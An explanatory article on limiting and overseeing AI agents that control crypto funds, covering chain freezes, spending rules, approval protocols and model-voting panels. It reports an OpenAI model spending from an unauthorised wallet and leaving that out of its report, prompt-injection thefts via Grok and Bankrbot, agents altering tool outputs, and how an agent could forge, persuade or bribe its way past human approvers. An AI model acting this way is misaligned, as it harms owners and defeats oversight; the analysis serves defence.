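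Trading platforms that serve Americans cannot legally offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin unless that issuer can and will obey such orders too. Marino and Juels expect agents to move to stablecoins with laxer controls. An agent could still do so under this rule, but it would have fewer places to spend or exchange the coins.

The Act guarantees that somebody can freeze the money but doesn't give the agent's owner the right to demand a freeze. A firm that discovers bad payments can ask the issuer for one, but it would need a court or agency to act before the issuer had to comply. An agent with no spending cap could empty its account long before then.

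### Why ether has no deny list

Ether has no issuer and no token contract. Ethereum's validators track its balances directly under the chain's rules, which contain no list of blocked addresses. Bitcoin also has no issuer or token contract, and its rules contain no such list.

An agent that holds stablecoins can therefore avoid an issuer's freeze by exchanging them for ether, which takes one transaction on a decentralised exchange. The USDC then belongs to the exchange's pool, which also holds many other people's tokens. Circle could freeze the pool, but that would harm all of those people and leave the agent's ether untouched. In a 2025 theft from Cetus, an exchange on the blockchain Sui, the thief swapped part of the stolen funds into USDC and then into ether, according to ForkLog's *Sui Validators Approve Plan to Restore $162 Million to Cetus Users*.

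A firm can close this route in advance by setting its smart account to let the agent pay only named suppliers in a stablecoin. The agent then can't call an exchange, so the issuer can still freeze its money. This works only while the account's rules hold, so the issuer is a backup in case the firm loses its own keys. An agent whose job is to trade couldn't do that job under this restriction.

### Which blockchains can freeze an account

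After Sui's validators froze most of the money from the Cetus theft, researchers at the exchange Bybit checked 166 blockchains for similar powers. Their *Blockchain Freezing Exposed* (2025) reports that 16 can freeze an address throughout the network, by one of three methods, and that another 19 could do so after changes to their code.

| Where the deny list is | Chains | How an address gets onto it | Who can see it |
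|---|---|---|---|
| In the validators' software | 5, including BNB Chain and VeChain | Developers release a new version and validators install it | Everyone |
| In each validator's settings file | 10, including Sui and Aptos | Each validator edits its file and restarts | Mainly validators and developers |
| In a contract on the chain | 1, HECO | An administrator, typically a group of signers, sends a transaction | Everyone |

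HECO's method is the fastest because it requires no restarts. Developers usually turn to the first method, releasing software that blocks an address, after a disaster. In October 2022 an attacker forged withdrawal proofs to create about $570 million worth of BNB Chain's own coin. The developers and validators paused the whole chain, then released software that blocked the attacker's address. The attacker got away with only about $100 million to $110 million.

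Bybit's count is useful as a first survey but not reliable as a complete count. The researchers wrote a prompt for the language model Claude Opus 4.1, refined it on Sui's code alone, then ran it on the other chains and checked the results by hand. The manual check found that the model had misclassified the chain Symbol as able to freeze accounts, based on a feature that only lets users refuse tokens from particular senders.

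Missed freezing mechanisms are harder to catch. After examining only one of Plume's two code repositories, the researchers concluded that the chain had no full freezing ability. They later found the mechanism in the other repository, yet Plume appears in neither of Bybit's two lists. The researchers also prompted the model to ignore third-party tokens, so the study doesn't show whether anyone can freeze those.

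Some of the chains disagree with their classification. In Protos' *Bybit freeze exposé highlights decentralization transparency issues*, VeChain said that it "categorically" has no built-in ability to freeze funds. It added that its software contains checks that let validators reject transactions with community approval, which makes the affected assets immovable. Bybit had found 469 blocked addresses, dating from a 2019 theft, in VeChain's public code. VeChain and Bybit seem to agree on what the code does but disagree on whether a power that needs community approval counts as built in.

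A chain's freeze may also have gaps. Protos describes a thief who moved about $3 million out of a frozen address on the chain Sonic. According to the security firm GoPlus, the freeze covered only Sonic's native coin, so other tokens could still be moved. An issuer can freeze its own token but not the chain's native coin, so stopping an agent that holds both may require both kinds of freeze.

Armin Reiter of A31 Labs told Protos that any blockchain can implement freezing, and that blockchains differ mainly in whether their validators or miners would accept it. The voting thresholds support this view. Where a third of the votes can block a transaction, validators already have the power to block it, and a settings file only makes that power more convenient to use.

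### How Sui froze the Cetus money

On May 22, 2025, an attacker exploited an arithmetic error in Cetus's contracts and took about $223 million. About $60 million left Sui before anyone could stop it. The remaining $162 million was at two addresses whose private keys only the attacker had.

Every Sui validator can list addresses in its settings file whose transactions it will ignore. Validators added the two addresses, and the money could no longer move once validators holding more than a third of the stake had done so. cryptonews' *Sui Foundation stays neutral as $162m hack recovery goes to vote* (2025) reports this share, based on Sui's public statement, and adds that each validator could also reverse its decision independently.

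Chainflow (2025), a company that runs one of these validators, compared the freeze to stopping the bleeding before treating an injury. It calculated that 19 entities together controlled more than a third of the stake, enough to freeze any account on Sui without anyone else's agreement.

Moving the money was a separate decision. Mysten Labs, the company that developed Sui, briefly proposed code for a recovery transaction that would skip the signature check, but withdrew it within hours after protests, according to Blockworks' *$160M in stolen funds puts Sui’s decentralization to the test*. Cetus then asked for a vote on a similar plan. The Sui Foundation, which supports the network's development, published the terms:

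1. **Vote.** Validators vote for up to seven days, weighted by stake. The foundation's own stake doesn't count.
2. **Approve.** More than half of the stake must vote yes or no, and the yes votes must outweigh the no votes.
3. **Upgrade.** New software lets one chosen address act as the thief's two addresses, for exactly two transactions specified in advance.
4. **Hold.** The money goes to a wallet that needs four of six signatures. Cetus, the foundation and the auditor OtterSec have two keys each, so no organisation can move it alone but any two can.

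Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted yes, and the vote ended early after two days. Jakobson reported in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that less than 1% voted no.

On a Byzantine fault-tolerant chain with 100 equal validators, 34 can block a transaction, but 67 have to agree to write one. *Mysticeti* (Chursin, 2025) gives about the same limits for Sui, with up to 33% of the stake faulty and at least 66% following the protocol. The freeze therefore needed validators with just over a third of the voting power. The transfer broke the existing rules because it lacked the owner's signature, so validators with more than two thirds of the voting power had to adopt new rules.

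The vote's own rule was much weaker than that. If just over half of the stake had taken part and split almost evenly, about a quarter of the total stake could have approved the plan. The plan would then have taken effect only if many validators that hadn't voted yes still installed the new software. The actual vote was 90.9% in favour, so the plan didn't depend on those validators.

A freeze of this kind lasts only as long as validators holding more than a third of the stake keep refusing the frozen addresses' transactions. Until the transfer, the thief's next transaction would have gone through if enough validators had removed the two addresses from their files.

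It is less clear how independent the validators were. A foundation representative told Blockworks that neither the foundation nor Mysten Labs can block addresses or control validators. That is formally correct, since each validator edits its own file. But Chainflow says that many validators depend on a significant amount of stake from the foundation, which can create conflicts of interest. A validator that might lose its place by refusing a request does not decide fully independently, so a freeze may require the agreement of fewer than 19 independent parties.

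Chainflow voted yes but objected to the speed of the vote. Sui's coin holders delegate their stake to validators and can express disagreement by moving it to another validator. They could hardly learn how their validator intended to vote, discuss it and move their stake within 48 hours.

### The DAO fork

Ethereum's community faced the same choice in June 2016, when the network still relied on miners. An attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth $50 million to $60 million, from The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract. The fund's rules delayed the attacker's withdrawals for several weeks, which gave the community time to react.

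The first plan was a freeze in which miners would refuse any transaction that moved the stolen ether. The developers dropped it after researchers found that a miner often can't tell which accounts a transaction will touch until the whole program has run. An attacker could flood the miners with long computations that touched the blocked fund only at the end, and the miners would have to run them, discard the results and collect no fee. Sui's freeze avoided this problem because validators could reject transactions by sender before running them.

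In July the developers released software that moved the ether to a contract from which investors could withdraw their money. The software changed balances from a certain block onwards but left the old transactions on the ledger, although Travers Smith describes this as rewriting the blockchain's history. Most users, miners and exchanges adopted the new software. Those who refused kept the old chain running as Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still had the coins.

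No fixed share of votes decided the outcome. A fork succeeds to the extent that people treat the new chain as the real one, so it can't be a routine way to stop an agent. The research firm Four Pillars (2025) notes that the Ethereum community didn't intervene after later large thefts, such as those from the Ronin and Poly Network bridges.

### A council that can sign for anyone

Arbitrum is a layer-2 network, which processes transactions itself and records the results on Ethereum. Any nine members of its twelve-person Security Council can together change its core contracts immediately. In April 2026 a thief took about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a service that issues tokens backed by staked ether, and moved part of the proceeds to Arbitrum. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reported that the council froze 30,766 ether worth about $71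 million, roughly a quarter of the amount stolen.

In its notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council describes how it moved the ether out of a raw-key account without having the key. An Ethereum contract called the inbox passes messages to Arbitrum and normally records who sent them. The council replaced the contract's code with a version that could name any sender, used it to send a transfer from the thief's address, and then restored the original code. All three steps took place in a single Ethereum transaction, so no one else could use the altered code. The ether went to an address from which only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release it.

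Ethereum's validators processed a correctly signed contract upgrade, as the rules required, whereas Sui's validators had to refuse transactions. An agent's key therefore controls funds on Arbitrum only as long as the council allows, regardless of the validator quorum underneath. Bybit had listed Arbitrum only among the chains that might gain a freezing ability, because the researchers were looking for deny lists, not the power to upgrade contracts.

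Reactions on Arbitrum's forum were mostly grateful, but several people asked what limited the council's power. Robby Greenfield, a commenter who supported the freeze, pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address, and that nothing in the mechanism restricted this to cases of theft. Others wanted the council to publish criteria for using the power and to say whether the authorities had requested the freeze. Travers Smith reports that the council acted with input from law enforcement.

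Releasing the money was harder than seizing it. Arbitrum's token holders voted in May, with 90.96% in favour, to give it to a fund for the victims. But a US court order of May 1 already restrained the transfer, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). People with unpaid court judgments against North Korea claimed the ether, and they had someone to pursue once the council had shown that it could control the money. Their lawyer, Charlie Gerstein, announced the restraining notice in the forum thread about the release, *[Constitutional] AIP*.

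The council used the same method again on October 30, the day after the Binance theft. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) reports that it froze 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens. At early November prices, these were worth about $31 million, or half a percent of what the thieves took. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that a vote on returning the funds to Binance reached its quorum of 150 million tokens in December, with 160.6 million in favour.

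All of these interventions followed thefts of millions of dollars. Four Pillars asks whether a network should freeze assets over a $20 theft, and if not, where the line is. Validators or a council would probably not intervene against an agent that wastes $20,000 of its owner's money. Relying on them is more realistic when an agent steals on a large scale.

### When a lawful refusal counts as a fault

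In the formal model, validators that together keep a valid transaction out count as faulty, whether they are helping a thief or obeying a judge. Sui's documentation page *Security* likewise lists "attempts to censor valid transactions" as misbehaviour for which coin holders can replace a validator. It also states that nobody else can operate on an owner's assets without the owner's signature. In the Cetus case, validators with over a third of the stake censored valid transactions, and a vote backed by over 90% of the stake approved an exception to the signature requirement.

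The freeze could be defended as a change to the rules instead of a breach of them. VeChain argues that once the community has approved a list, a transaction from a listed address is invalid, so a validator that rejects it is behaving correctly. This argument works if validators with more than two thirds of the votes have adopted the rule, because they can then run the chain under it. It doesn't apply to a third of the validators acting on their own. If 34 out of 100 validators refuse a transaction that the other 66 consider valid, they exceed the fault limit of 33, and the theorem no longer guarantees liveness.

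The 19 entities that could freeze a thief's funds on Sui could also block an owner's order revoking an agent's key, because they can refuse any transaction. Marino and Juels write that nobody can halt a transaction without controlling a majority of a blockchain's nodes. This is roughly true of Bitcoin and Ethereum, but on chains like Sui it overstates how hard it is to block an agent's payments or its owner's orders.

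Critics of the Sui freeze worry mainly about future freezes. David Rodriguez of Blockworks Advisory called it a slippery slope, and others expected regulators to demand freezes once validators had shown they could coordinate one. Marc Zeller, who works on governance at the lending service Aave, wrote that Aave would never deploy on Sui. A lender takes on business risk by using a chain where a few organisations can block a repayment, even if every freeze so far has been justified.

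Four Pillars defends intervention by comparing decentralisation to freedom, which is also limited when it harms other people's property. It expects institutions to prefer a chain that can freeze stolen money under clear rules over one where recovery is impossible. But it criticises Sui for not having such rules beforehand, and questions why a network should take responsibility for an error in one exchange's code.

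Mistakes are another reason to have rules. Travers Smith warns that investigators may trace stolen assets to the address of an innocent person, who could then have a claim against whoever received the money and perhaps against the governance bodies that moved it. An agent's address carries an added risk of such a mistake because the agent may have accepted stolen tokens as payment for honest work.

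A power to freeze assets seems easier to justify if many independent parties must exercise it together, under criteria published in advance, and if it expires unless they renew it. Sui only partly met the first condition, and neither Sui nor Arbitrum had published criteria. An issuer's deny list does not meet the first condition at all, because one company controls it, but under the GENIUS Act courts can at least review the orders behind many of its freezes.

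### Inclusion lists

Ethereum's developers, by contrast, are working to make transactions harder to exclude. Most validators there buy their blocks from specialised companies called builders, and a few builders make most blocks. After the US sanctioned the mixer Tornado Cash in 2022, many of the services that pass blocks from builders to validators left its transactions out. At the peak in November 2022, about 79% of new blocks came through such services. A sanctioned transaction would still usually get into one of the remaining blocks within about a minute. Exclusion by most builders therefore delays an agent's payment without freezing its money.

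EIP-7805, a proposal also known as FOCIL, would remove most of that delay:

1. **List.** For each block, the protocol picks 16 validators at random. Each publishes a short list of valid transactions that it has seen waiting on the public network.
2. **Build.** Whoever assembles the block has to include every listed transaction that is still valid and fits.
3. **Enforce.** The other validators vote only for a block that meets this requirement, so a block that leaves out a listed transaction normally loses its place on the chain.

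One honest list out of 16 is enough. If 90% of validators leave a certain transaction off their lists, the probability that all 16 lists omit it is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%, so the transaction still appears on at least one list for roughly four blocks out of five.

Early in 2026, Ethereum's developers chose the proposal as a main feature of the Hegotá upgrade, which is also due to bring frame transactions. Inclusion lists are not yet in force. Some opponents argue that the rule would force validators to support blocks containing sanctioned payments, exposing US validators to legal risk.

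Inclusion lists would make refusal by builders nearly useless as a way to stop an agent. They wouldn't protect the agent from validators with about half of the voting weight, who could still reject every block containing its payments. They also wouldn't weaken an issuer's deny list, because a transfer from a frozen address would get into a block but the stablecoin's contract would then reject it. On Arbitrum, they wouldn't help an agent against the council, which acts through its own valid transactions.

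The same rule would protect an owner's order to revoke the agent's key. Hostile builders can delay such an order today, but with inclusion lists it would normally get onto the chain within a block or two, as long as most validators enforced the rule.

An attacker could still try to keep the order out by filling every block with other transactions, since full blocks are exempt. This soon becomes expensive because Ethereum's base fee rises by up to 12.5% after each full block. After 40 full blocks, or eight minutes, the fee would be about 110 times as high. But the firm's order must also offer enough to cover the higher fee, or it becomes invalid and loses its protection.

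The other gap is that EIP-7805 determines whether a transaction gets into a block but not its position there, so a builder could put the agent's last payments ahead of the revocation. And because the 16 validators build their lists from the public pool of pending transactions, the agent can see the revocation before it takes effect. A firm could instead send the revocation privately to a builder, which hides it from the agent but loses the protection of the lists. If the firm trusts at least one large builder, it could try the private route first, then publish the revocation if it hasn't been included after a few blocks.

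## Correctly signed actions that are wrong

The freezes on Sui and Arbitrum followed thefts that somebody had noticed and reported. A blockchain does not detect when an agent spends its owner's money badly. In Byzantine fault tolerance theorems, a validator only has to follow the protocol to count as "correct". A correct validator therefore accepts a payment that has a valid signature and sufficient funds, even if the agent misread its instructions or a stranger tricked it.

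A valid signature doesn't show that the signer had permission to use the key. In June 2026, an OpenAI research model that was updating a crypto trading app needed tokens to pay fees on Sepolia, a test version of Ethereum. After failing to get free tokens, it spent some from a wallet it had no permission to use, according to Grigera Naón's *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (2026), though the tokens had little real-world value. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) adds that the model left the spending out of its report. A validator could not have told from anything on the test network whether OpenAI had given permission.

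### What a contract can check

Owners can add their own rules through a smart account, but some rules can't be enforced by any contract. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out the limits of mechanisms that monitor a program step by step and halt it when its next step would break a rule. Schneider doesn't discuss smart contracts, but an account with spending rules fits the description well, since it checks each payment before it happens and can reject it.

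Schneider proves that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

1. It judges each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other runs that might have happened.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing the program does later can make the run acceptable. The monitor can't let a bad step pass in the hope that a later one will put it right, because the program might stop first.
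3. A run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties, meaning that some specified bad thing never happens. One example is the blockchain guarantee that no two correct validators accept conflicting histories.

A daily spending cap with a list of recipients is another such rule, and the account can enforce it by storing only the list and the total spent so far that day. Rules like these are easy to combine, because running two monitors together enforces both rules.

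In one of Schneider's examples, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver the service. It can't guarantee delivery, because the seller can stop. A firm can partly avoid this problem by having a contract hold the money until someone confirms delivery. The rule then becomes "no money leaves before confirmation", which is a safety property, but the firm has to trust whoever confirms delivery.

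Deadlines cause a similar difficulty. A monitor can stop a program but can't keep a deadline from passing, so it can't make an agent repay a loan by Friday. An agent can therefore cost its owner money by doing nothing, and limiting its payments wouldn't prevent that.

A rule can also meet all three conditions and still be impossible for a contract to enforce. "Never pay a fraudster" is a safety property, since the bad event happens at a definite payment. But Schneider's monitors have to compute their answer from the current step and what they have stored. A contract can read an address, an amount, a token and a time, which don't show whether an invoice is genuine. It also can't enforce "Never make a payment that the owner would reject", because it has no access to the owner's opinion.

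The owner can enforce a stricter rule in place of the one they want. Schneider warns that the stricter rule may also forbid harmless actions, and that the strictest possible rule forbids everything. The table applies this idea to a firm's agent.

| What the firm wants | What a contract can enforce | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No payments to fraudsters | Payments only to listed addresses | A listed supplier cheats, or an honest new one has to wait |
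| No overpriced purchases | At most 500 dollars a day | The agent pays 400 dollars for something worth 40 |
| No double payments | One payment per invoice number | The seller sends the same bill under a new number |
| No payments the owner would reject | The owner's signature above 500 dollars | The owner signs without reading |

Schneider's result also depends on the monitor being able to observe every relevant step, being able to stop the program, and being protected from tampering by the program. A smart account is well protected if the agent's session key can't change the account's rules. But it monitors only its own transactions, so it misses what the agent does with other accounts.

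### Three losses that rules could have limited

In February 2026, the agent Lobstar Wilde gave away a large sum without anyone attacking it. Its developer, who writes as pashpashpash, had given it a wallet containing $50,000 (*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*). Strangers created a token in the agent's name and sent it 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and giving it to people who begged online.

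Then a software error made its conversation history unusable, and the developer started a new session. The agent read its old messages and picked up the habit again, but didn't learn that it already owned 52 million tokens. It bought about $300 worth for a man who said his uncle had tetanus. When it checked its balance, it mistook the whole amount for the new purchase and sent all of it.

The developer values the gift at about $450,000. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) and SolanaFloor give $441,000, while ForkLog gives about $250,000. The estimates may differ because the token was days old and had no settled price.

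A limit on the number of tokens per transfer would have worked. At the developer's valuation of just under a cent per token, a limit of 50,000 tokens would have allowed the intended gift and kept any mistaken transfer to about 430 dollars. A list of approved recipients would not have helped, because the agent regularly tipped strangers.

In the second case, an attacker manipulated two AI systems in turn. Bankrbot is an agent that carries out trades and transfers that people request on the social network X. Its maker, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that deals with it, including that of Grok, xAI's AI model. On May 4, 2026, an attacker posted a payment instruction in Morse code. Grok translated it in a public reply. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens.

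CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* puts their value at roughly $155,000 to $200,000, and OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) at $150,000 to $200,000. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives $200,000. Nobody stole a private key. About 80% of the money was returned, according to Bankr. A group representing the token's community said the attacker offered to return it only after they had identified him, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

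Bankr had already announced that its agent would stop responding to Grok after someone got Grok to hand over about 4 ether in March 2025, according to Bankless. The block was in the agent's code, and the developers left it out when they rewrote the agent. A list of approved recipients in a smart account would have remained in place after the rewrite and stopped the later transfer, since the attacker's address would not have been on it. A spending limit would have reduced the loss. But somebody has to set such rules, and Bankr's founder said nobody at xAI administered this wallet.

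The third agent, AIXBT, comments on cryptocurrency markets. On March 18, 2025, it sent an attacker about 55 ether. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) puts the loss at about $100,000, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* puts it at about $106,200.

Accounts differ on whether the attacker fooled the model. Marino and Juels call the incident a command injection attack, whereas the agent's maintainer said publicly that it was "not a result of agent manipulation". According to the maintainer, the attacker had broken into the dashboard the team used to run the agent. The AI Incident Database likewise describes two fraudulent prompts that the attacker queued there. If these accounts are right, the agent followed instructions from its operators' dashboard, as it was supposed to, and better resistance to deceptive messages might not have helped. A cap on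 transfers or a list of allowed recipients would have helped, but only if nobody could change it from the same dashboard.

### How well current models handle money

Incident reports don't show how often agents spend badly, because they leave out the payments that go well. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) measured this by giving 12 models small budgets of real stablecoins and asking them to buy data over x402. In 80 payment tasks, the sellers were simulated and some cheated. A program compared each payment on the chain with the seller's quote, the goods delivered and the agent's expense report.

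Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra each failed only one task and never made a payment or budget error. Nine of the 12 models, however, fell for a seller's trap at least once. When a seller asked agents to pay again for data they had already bought, they did so in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine.

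In 110 of the 175 failed payment runs, the main error was that the agent paid twice or paid more than the listed price. A simple program can catch both errors by comparing each request with past receipts and a price list, as Chen and colleagues recommend. A smart account could run the same checks if every payment carried an item number and the contract had the price list. In another 25 runs, the main error was a wrong final answer, which no check on the payment would reveal.

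In their main result, Chen and colleagues estimate waste ranging from 21.0 dollars per 100 spent for Claude Fable 5.2 to 70.8 for GPT-6 Luna. These figures depend on how they count waste. They assign half of the 100 dollars to payment tasks and half to 76 research questions. A failed payment task counts as wasted in full, including the cost of running the model. A research answer that earns 80 points out of 100 counts as 20% wasted.

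For Claude Fable 5.2, research accounts for 19.60 of the 21.0 dollars, and almost all of that is the cost of running the model on answers that lost points. Sellers received only about 15 cents of the 50 dollars assigned to research. The estimate therefore mostly reflects the quality of the answers and does not show that dishonest sellers take a fifth of what the best agent spends.

Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway they used to test the models, so they have a commercial interest in agents that buy things. They also ran each task only once per model. With 79 successes in 80 tries, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 93% to nearly 100%. At 93%, an agent that did 40 such tasks a day would fail almost three of them.

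### Compensation for broken promises

If some wrong payments will always get through, an agent's provider can promise to compensate the user. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a system for this in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*. The provider registers promises in a smart contract and deposits money to back them, and the agent's software records every action. If a user reports a violation, an independent verifier checks the records, and the contract pays the user a fixed sum if the agent broke the promise. A provider that doesn't hand over matching records within three days loses the claim.

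The system covers only objective promises. In the paper's examples, a program can check a promise never to send money to a certain account number, but not a promise never to pay people the user dislikes. Across three sets of agent tests, the system found a violation in only 63.6% of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% when the software recorded permissions and actions as structured data instead of leaving them in the conversation. The system wrongly flagged 6.7% of cases without a violation with the original software and 7.4% with the changed version.

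This form of correction doesn't require the recipient's cooperation. The provider pays the user a fixed sum, and the recipient keeps the original payment. The correction is complete only if the fixed sum is at least as large as the loss.

### When the agent can reach its approvers

A person can judge things that a contract can't, such as whether an invoice looks genuine. Requiring a person's approval helps only if the agent can't supply that approval itself. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could often get past the approval steps in existing products. The paper, which Juels co-wrote, examines what it would take to make a human's role "inalienable", so that an agent can't remove it.

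Their model has three parties. The human approves or refuses, the service carries out approved actions, and the platform is the computer through which the human reaches the service. The agent controls the platform completely. At a firm, the platform might be an employee's laptop on which the agent also works, and the service might be the server that holds the second share of a key. A good approval protocol needs two properties:

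- **Completeness.** If everyone follows the protocol and the human approves a message, the service accepts the approval.
- **Approval-binding.** Whatever the agent does, the service accepts an approval for a message only if the human saw a request for that message and approved it.

Either one is easy to achieve alone. A service that accepts everything is complete, and a service that accepts nothing is approval-binding.

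Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no protocol can have both if these three are the only parties. Suppose the protocol is complete. Everything the human sends or receives passes through the platform, so the agent can run its own copy of the human's side of the protocol, have the copy approve a $20,000 payment to a stranger, and send the result to the service. The service receives exactly what a real approval would have produced, so it has to accept, even if the human refused. In the Byzantine generals problem, Lieutenant 1 likewise could not distinguish two situations that produced identical messages.

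The theorem holds even if the human can do cryptography in their head. A password doesn't help either, because in this model the human has to set it up through the platform. Even if the password were agreed in person, the agent would get it the first time the human typed it on the laptop.

### What a trusted device adds

The way out is a fourth party that the agent can't control, such as a separate device or a bank branch where people deal with each other in person. But having a trusted device isn't enough, because the agent may be able to impersonate it or deceive the person using it. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a protocol with both properties exists if and only if two conditions hold:

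1. Between the human and the device, either the device can show the human something that the agent can't read, or the human can send the device something that the agent can't forge.
2. Between the device and the service, either the service can send the device something that the agent can't read, or the device can send the service something that the agent can't forge.

A security key with a button but no screen fails the first condition. The laptop might display a payment of 30 dollars while the key signs one of 20,000, and the person who presses the button can't tell. A typical hardware wallet has a screen but fails the second condition, because it can't prove to the service that it created a given key. The agent could register a key of its own and claim that it came from the wallet.

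Breckenridge and colleagues also consider a human who wants to hand the job over to the agent, perhaps out of laziness or to have something to blame later. They call a protocol strong if it still works with such a human, and weak if it works only with an honest one.

| Device | Works with an honest human | Works with a human who wants to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger hardware wallet or phone running Countersign | Yes | Yes |
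| Bank card with a card reader | Yes | No |
| Security key without a screen | No | No |
| Authenticator app | No | No |
| Code sent by text message or email | No | No |

Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype called Countersign. At enrolment, the device creates a signing key in secure hardware and sends the service an attestation that the key can't leave that hardware. For each approval, the device displays the message, the human confirms with a fingerprint, a face scan or a physical action on the hardware wallet, and the device signs what it displayed. The service checks the signature before it acts. The team tested all three versions, for Android, iPhone and Ledger, on real devices.

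The phone versions depend on the phone's operating system to display the message accurately. On Android, each approval comes with fresh evidence that the system is unmodified. Apple offers no equivalent, so the iPhone version has to assume that the system is unmodified. All versions also depend on the manufacturer that signs the attestations. A user who loses the device has to enrol a new one, since any way of recovering the old key would also let the user give that key to an agent.

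Breckenridge and colleagues state that Countersign doesn't address approvers who approve everything without checking, requests that people misunderstand, or the choice of which actions need approval. An approver who believes a false invoice gives a genuine approval, and the protocol delivers it faithfully.

The model also lets the agent block or delay any message, so an owner can't rely on the same channel to send a stop order. A session key that expires unless a human renews it through Countersign would avoid this problem, though Breckenridge and colleagues don't propose it.

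### Why a fixed fault limit is a weak assumption

The theorems about validators and key shares assume that at most *f* validators are faulty, or that the agent's side has fewer than *t* shares. They don't give the probability that this assumption is true. An operator can estimate that probability from past failures if machines break down by accident. But an agent that benefits from every signer it wins over may keep trying until the assumption is false.

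**Persuasion.** Suppose a payment needs three of five approvals and the agent holds one, so it must persuade two of the other four people. If each wrongly approves a bad request 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two will do so only about 0.06% of the time. Now suppose the agent can argue for the same payment 50 times, and approvals remain valid once given. Each person then approves at some point with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, and the agent gets the two approvals it needs about 52% of the time, even though the threshold is still three of five.

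The true figure could be worse, because people who read the same misleading summary tend to make the same mistake, and an agent often writes that summary. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in that found agents had altered what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. The OpenAI model that used a wallet without permission left the wallet use out of its report. An approver should therefore check the ledger and the original invoice rather than rely on the agent's summary.

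An agent that needs two more signatures to take 100,000 dollars could bribe two signers with 40,000 dollars each and keep 20,000. Validators on many chains risk losing their deposits if they sign conflicting blocks, but an employee who approves a bad payment may be able to call it an honest mistake. If a spending cap limits the agent to 500 dollars a day, it can't offer anyone enough to be worth the risk, provided that the same signers can't quickly raise the cap.

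The agent may also break into the signers' devices. If the devices all run the same software, one flaw could give the agent every key share at once.

Hardware, separate staff and delays can each restore part of the original assumption. Devices that meet the conditions for strong I-HITL prevent the agent from forging approvals through a laptop it controls. The agent then has to persuade people or break the device, which is much harder to do unnoticed.

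Separate staff make it more reasonable to assume that the signers err independently. The firm could choose approvers who don't work with the agent, can't receive messages from it and get their information from different sources. It could also pick the approvers for each large payment at random, so that the agent doesn't know in advance whom to persuade or pay. Limiting how often the agent may resubmit a refused request would rule out the 50 attempts in the example.

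A delay gives people who weren't fooled a chance to overrule those who were. In the example, suppose an approved payment waits 24 hours, any of the four people can cancel it, and each one who didn't approve it has a 70% chance of noticing it. The agent's chance of success falls from 52% to about 10%. Each person must be able to cancel alone, because requiring three signatures to cancel would give the agent another group to persuade.

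More approvals also mean more work, and tired people read less carefully. A firm might therefore use other AI models to check most payments, but the models can make the same errors.

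## Several models voting on an action

AI models can check an agent's payments by voting much as validators do, as deVadoss and Artzt propose in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025). Several models judge each action, and the system carries it out only if a quorum agrees.

### The case for a panel

A panel needs 3*f* + 1 models to tolerate *f* faulty ones, so it needs four to tolerate one. All four receive the same request, and each runs in isolation, so a faulty model can affect the outcome only through its own vote. A firm could enforce the result by giving each model's server one share of a 3-of-4 key. If a planted instruction deceived only one model, no money would move.

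The main attraction of voting is that nobody has to know which model is faulty, or why. deVadoss and Artzt argue that other safety methods try to make a single model trustworthy and fall short. Attackers can get around a model's guardrails by rewording their prompts, mathematical proofs of good behaviour don't scale to large models, and a model may only pretend to follow its safety rules. In a quorum, an honest mistake, a hijacked model and a deceptive model each count as one bad vote. Spacecraft engineers have used the same idea. The Space Shuttle had four flight computers running in step that could vote out one that disagreed with the rest.

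But those four computers ran the same software, so a single bug could have affected them all. The Shuttle therefore carried a fifth computer with independently written software. deVadoss and Artzt likewise require the models in their design to be diverse, and recommend different architectures, training data, hardware and suppliers. They concede that models trained towards the same flawed goal could "consistently agree on a bad decision". Their paper reports no experiments, so it does not show whether the available models are diverse enough.

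A panel also changes who can stop the agent. If every payment needs three of four votes, the firm can freeze the account by switching off two of the models. Two model suppliers could do the same by withdrawing their service, and so could an attacker who knocked two of the servers offline.

### Deciding what counts as the same answer

Unlike validators, language models don't produce identical outputs. Given the same invoice, one might write "Pay Acme 300 dollars" and another "Settle invoice 1187 in full", and either might word its answer differently on a second run. deVadoss and Artzt mention a quick voting method in which each model publishes a hash of its output and the vote ends if all the hashes match. The two answers about the invoice would have different hashes even if they specified the same payment.

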